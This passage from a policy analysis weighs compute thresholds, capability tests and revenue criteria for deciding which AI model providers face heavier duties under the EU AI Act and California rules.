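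Choosing a fixed number of top models has the same weakness. In the mid-2025 list, the tenth-largest model is at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the eleventh at 3.4 × 10^25, a difference of 6%. The twentieth and twenty-first differ by 9%. Very few published estimates are accurate enough to rank models that finely.

### Capability tests and other criteria

A regulator could instead use compute only to decide which models need a capability test, and base the provider's duties on the result. An error in the compute estimate would then matter less, because a provider wrongly placed above the threshold would have to pay for some testing but wouldn't automatically take on the other duties. The regulator could therefore set a lower threshold for the test. If it were 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would still have to be tested even if its provider had estimated only half the true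 total.

The AI Act already contains a limited version of this, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Making tests the main criterion would go further, but a pass mark is also a threshold. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly on average will typically score between 68.5% and 71.5% on a test of 1,000 questions, so it would pass about half the time if the pass mark were 70%. Developers can also lower a model's score on a known test more easily than they can hide a month of computing.

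Timing is a harder problem because nobody can test a model before it exists. A test could therefore replace the threshold for duties that begin at release, but not for those that apply during training.

Other criteria are based on the company or its users. The Joint Research Centre published a separate study on a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, and California attaches its heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An advantage of using revenue is that measurement error would put hardly any company within 30% of the limit. But a revenue test would sort the developers of the six models just above 10^25 oddly. Aramco and Huawei would face the heavier duties because of their income from oil and telecommunications equipment, while Mistral and Inflection, whose main business was AI models, would probably have been exempt in mid-2025.
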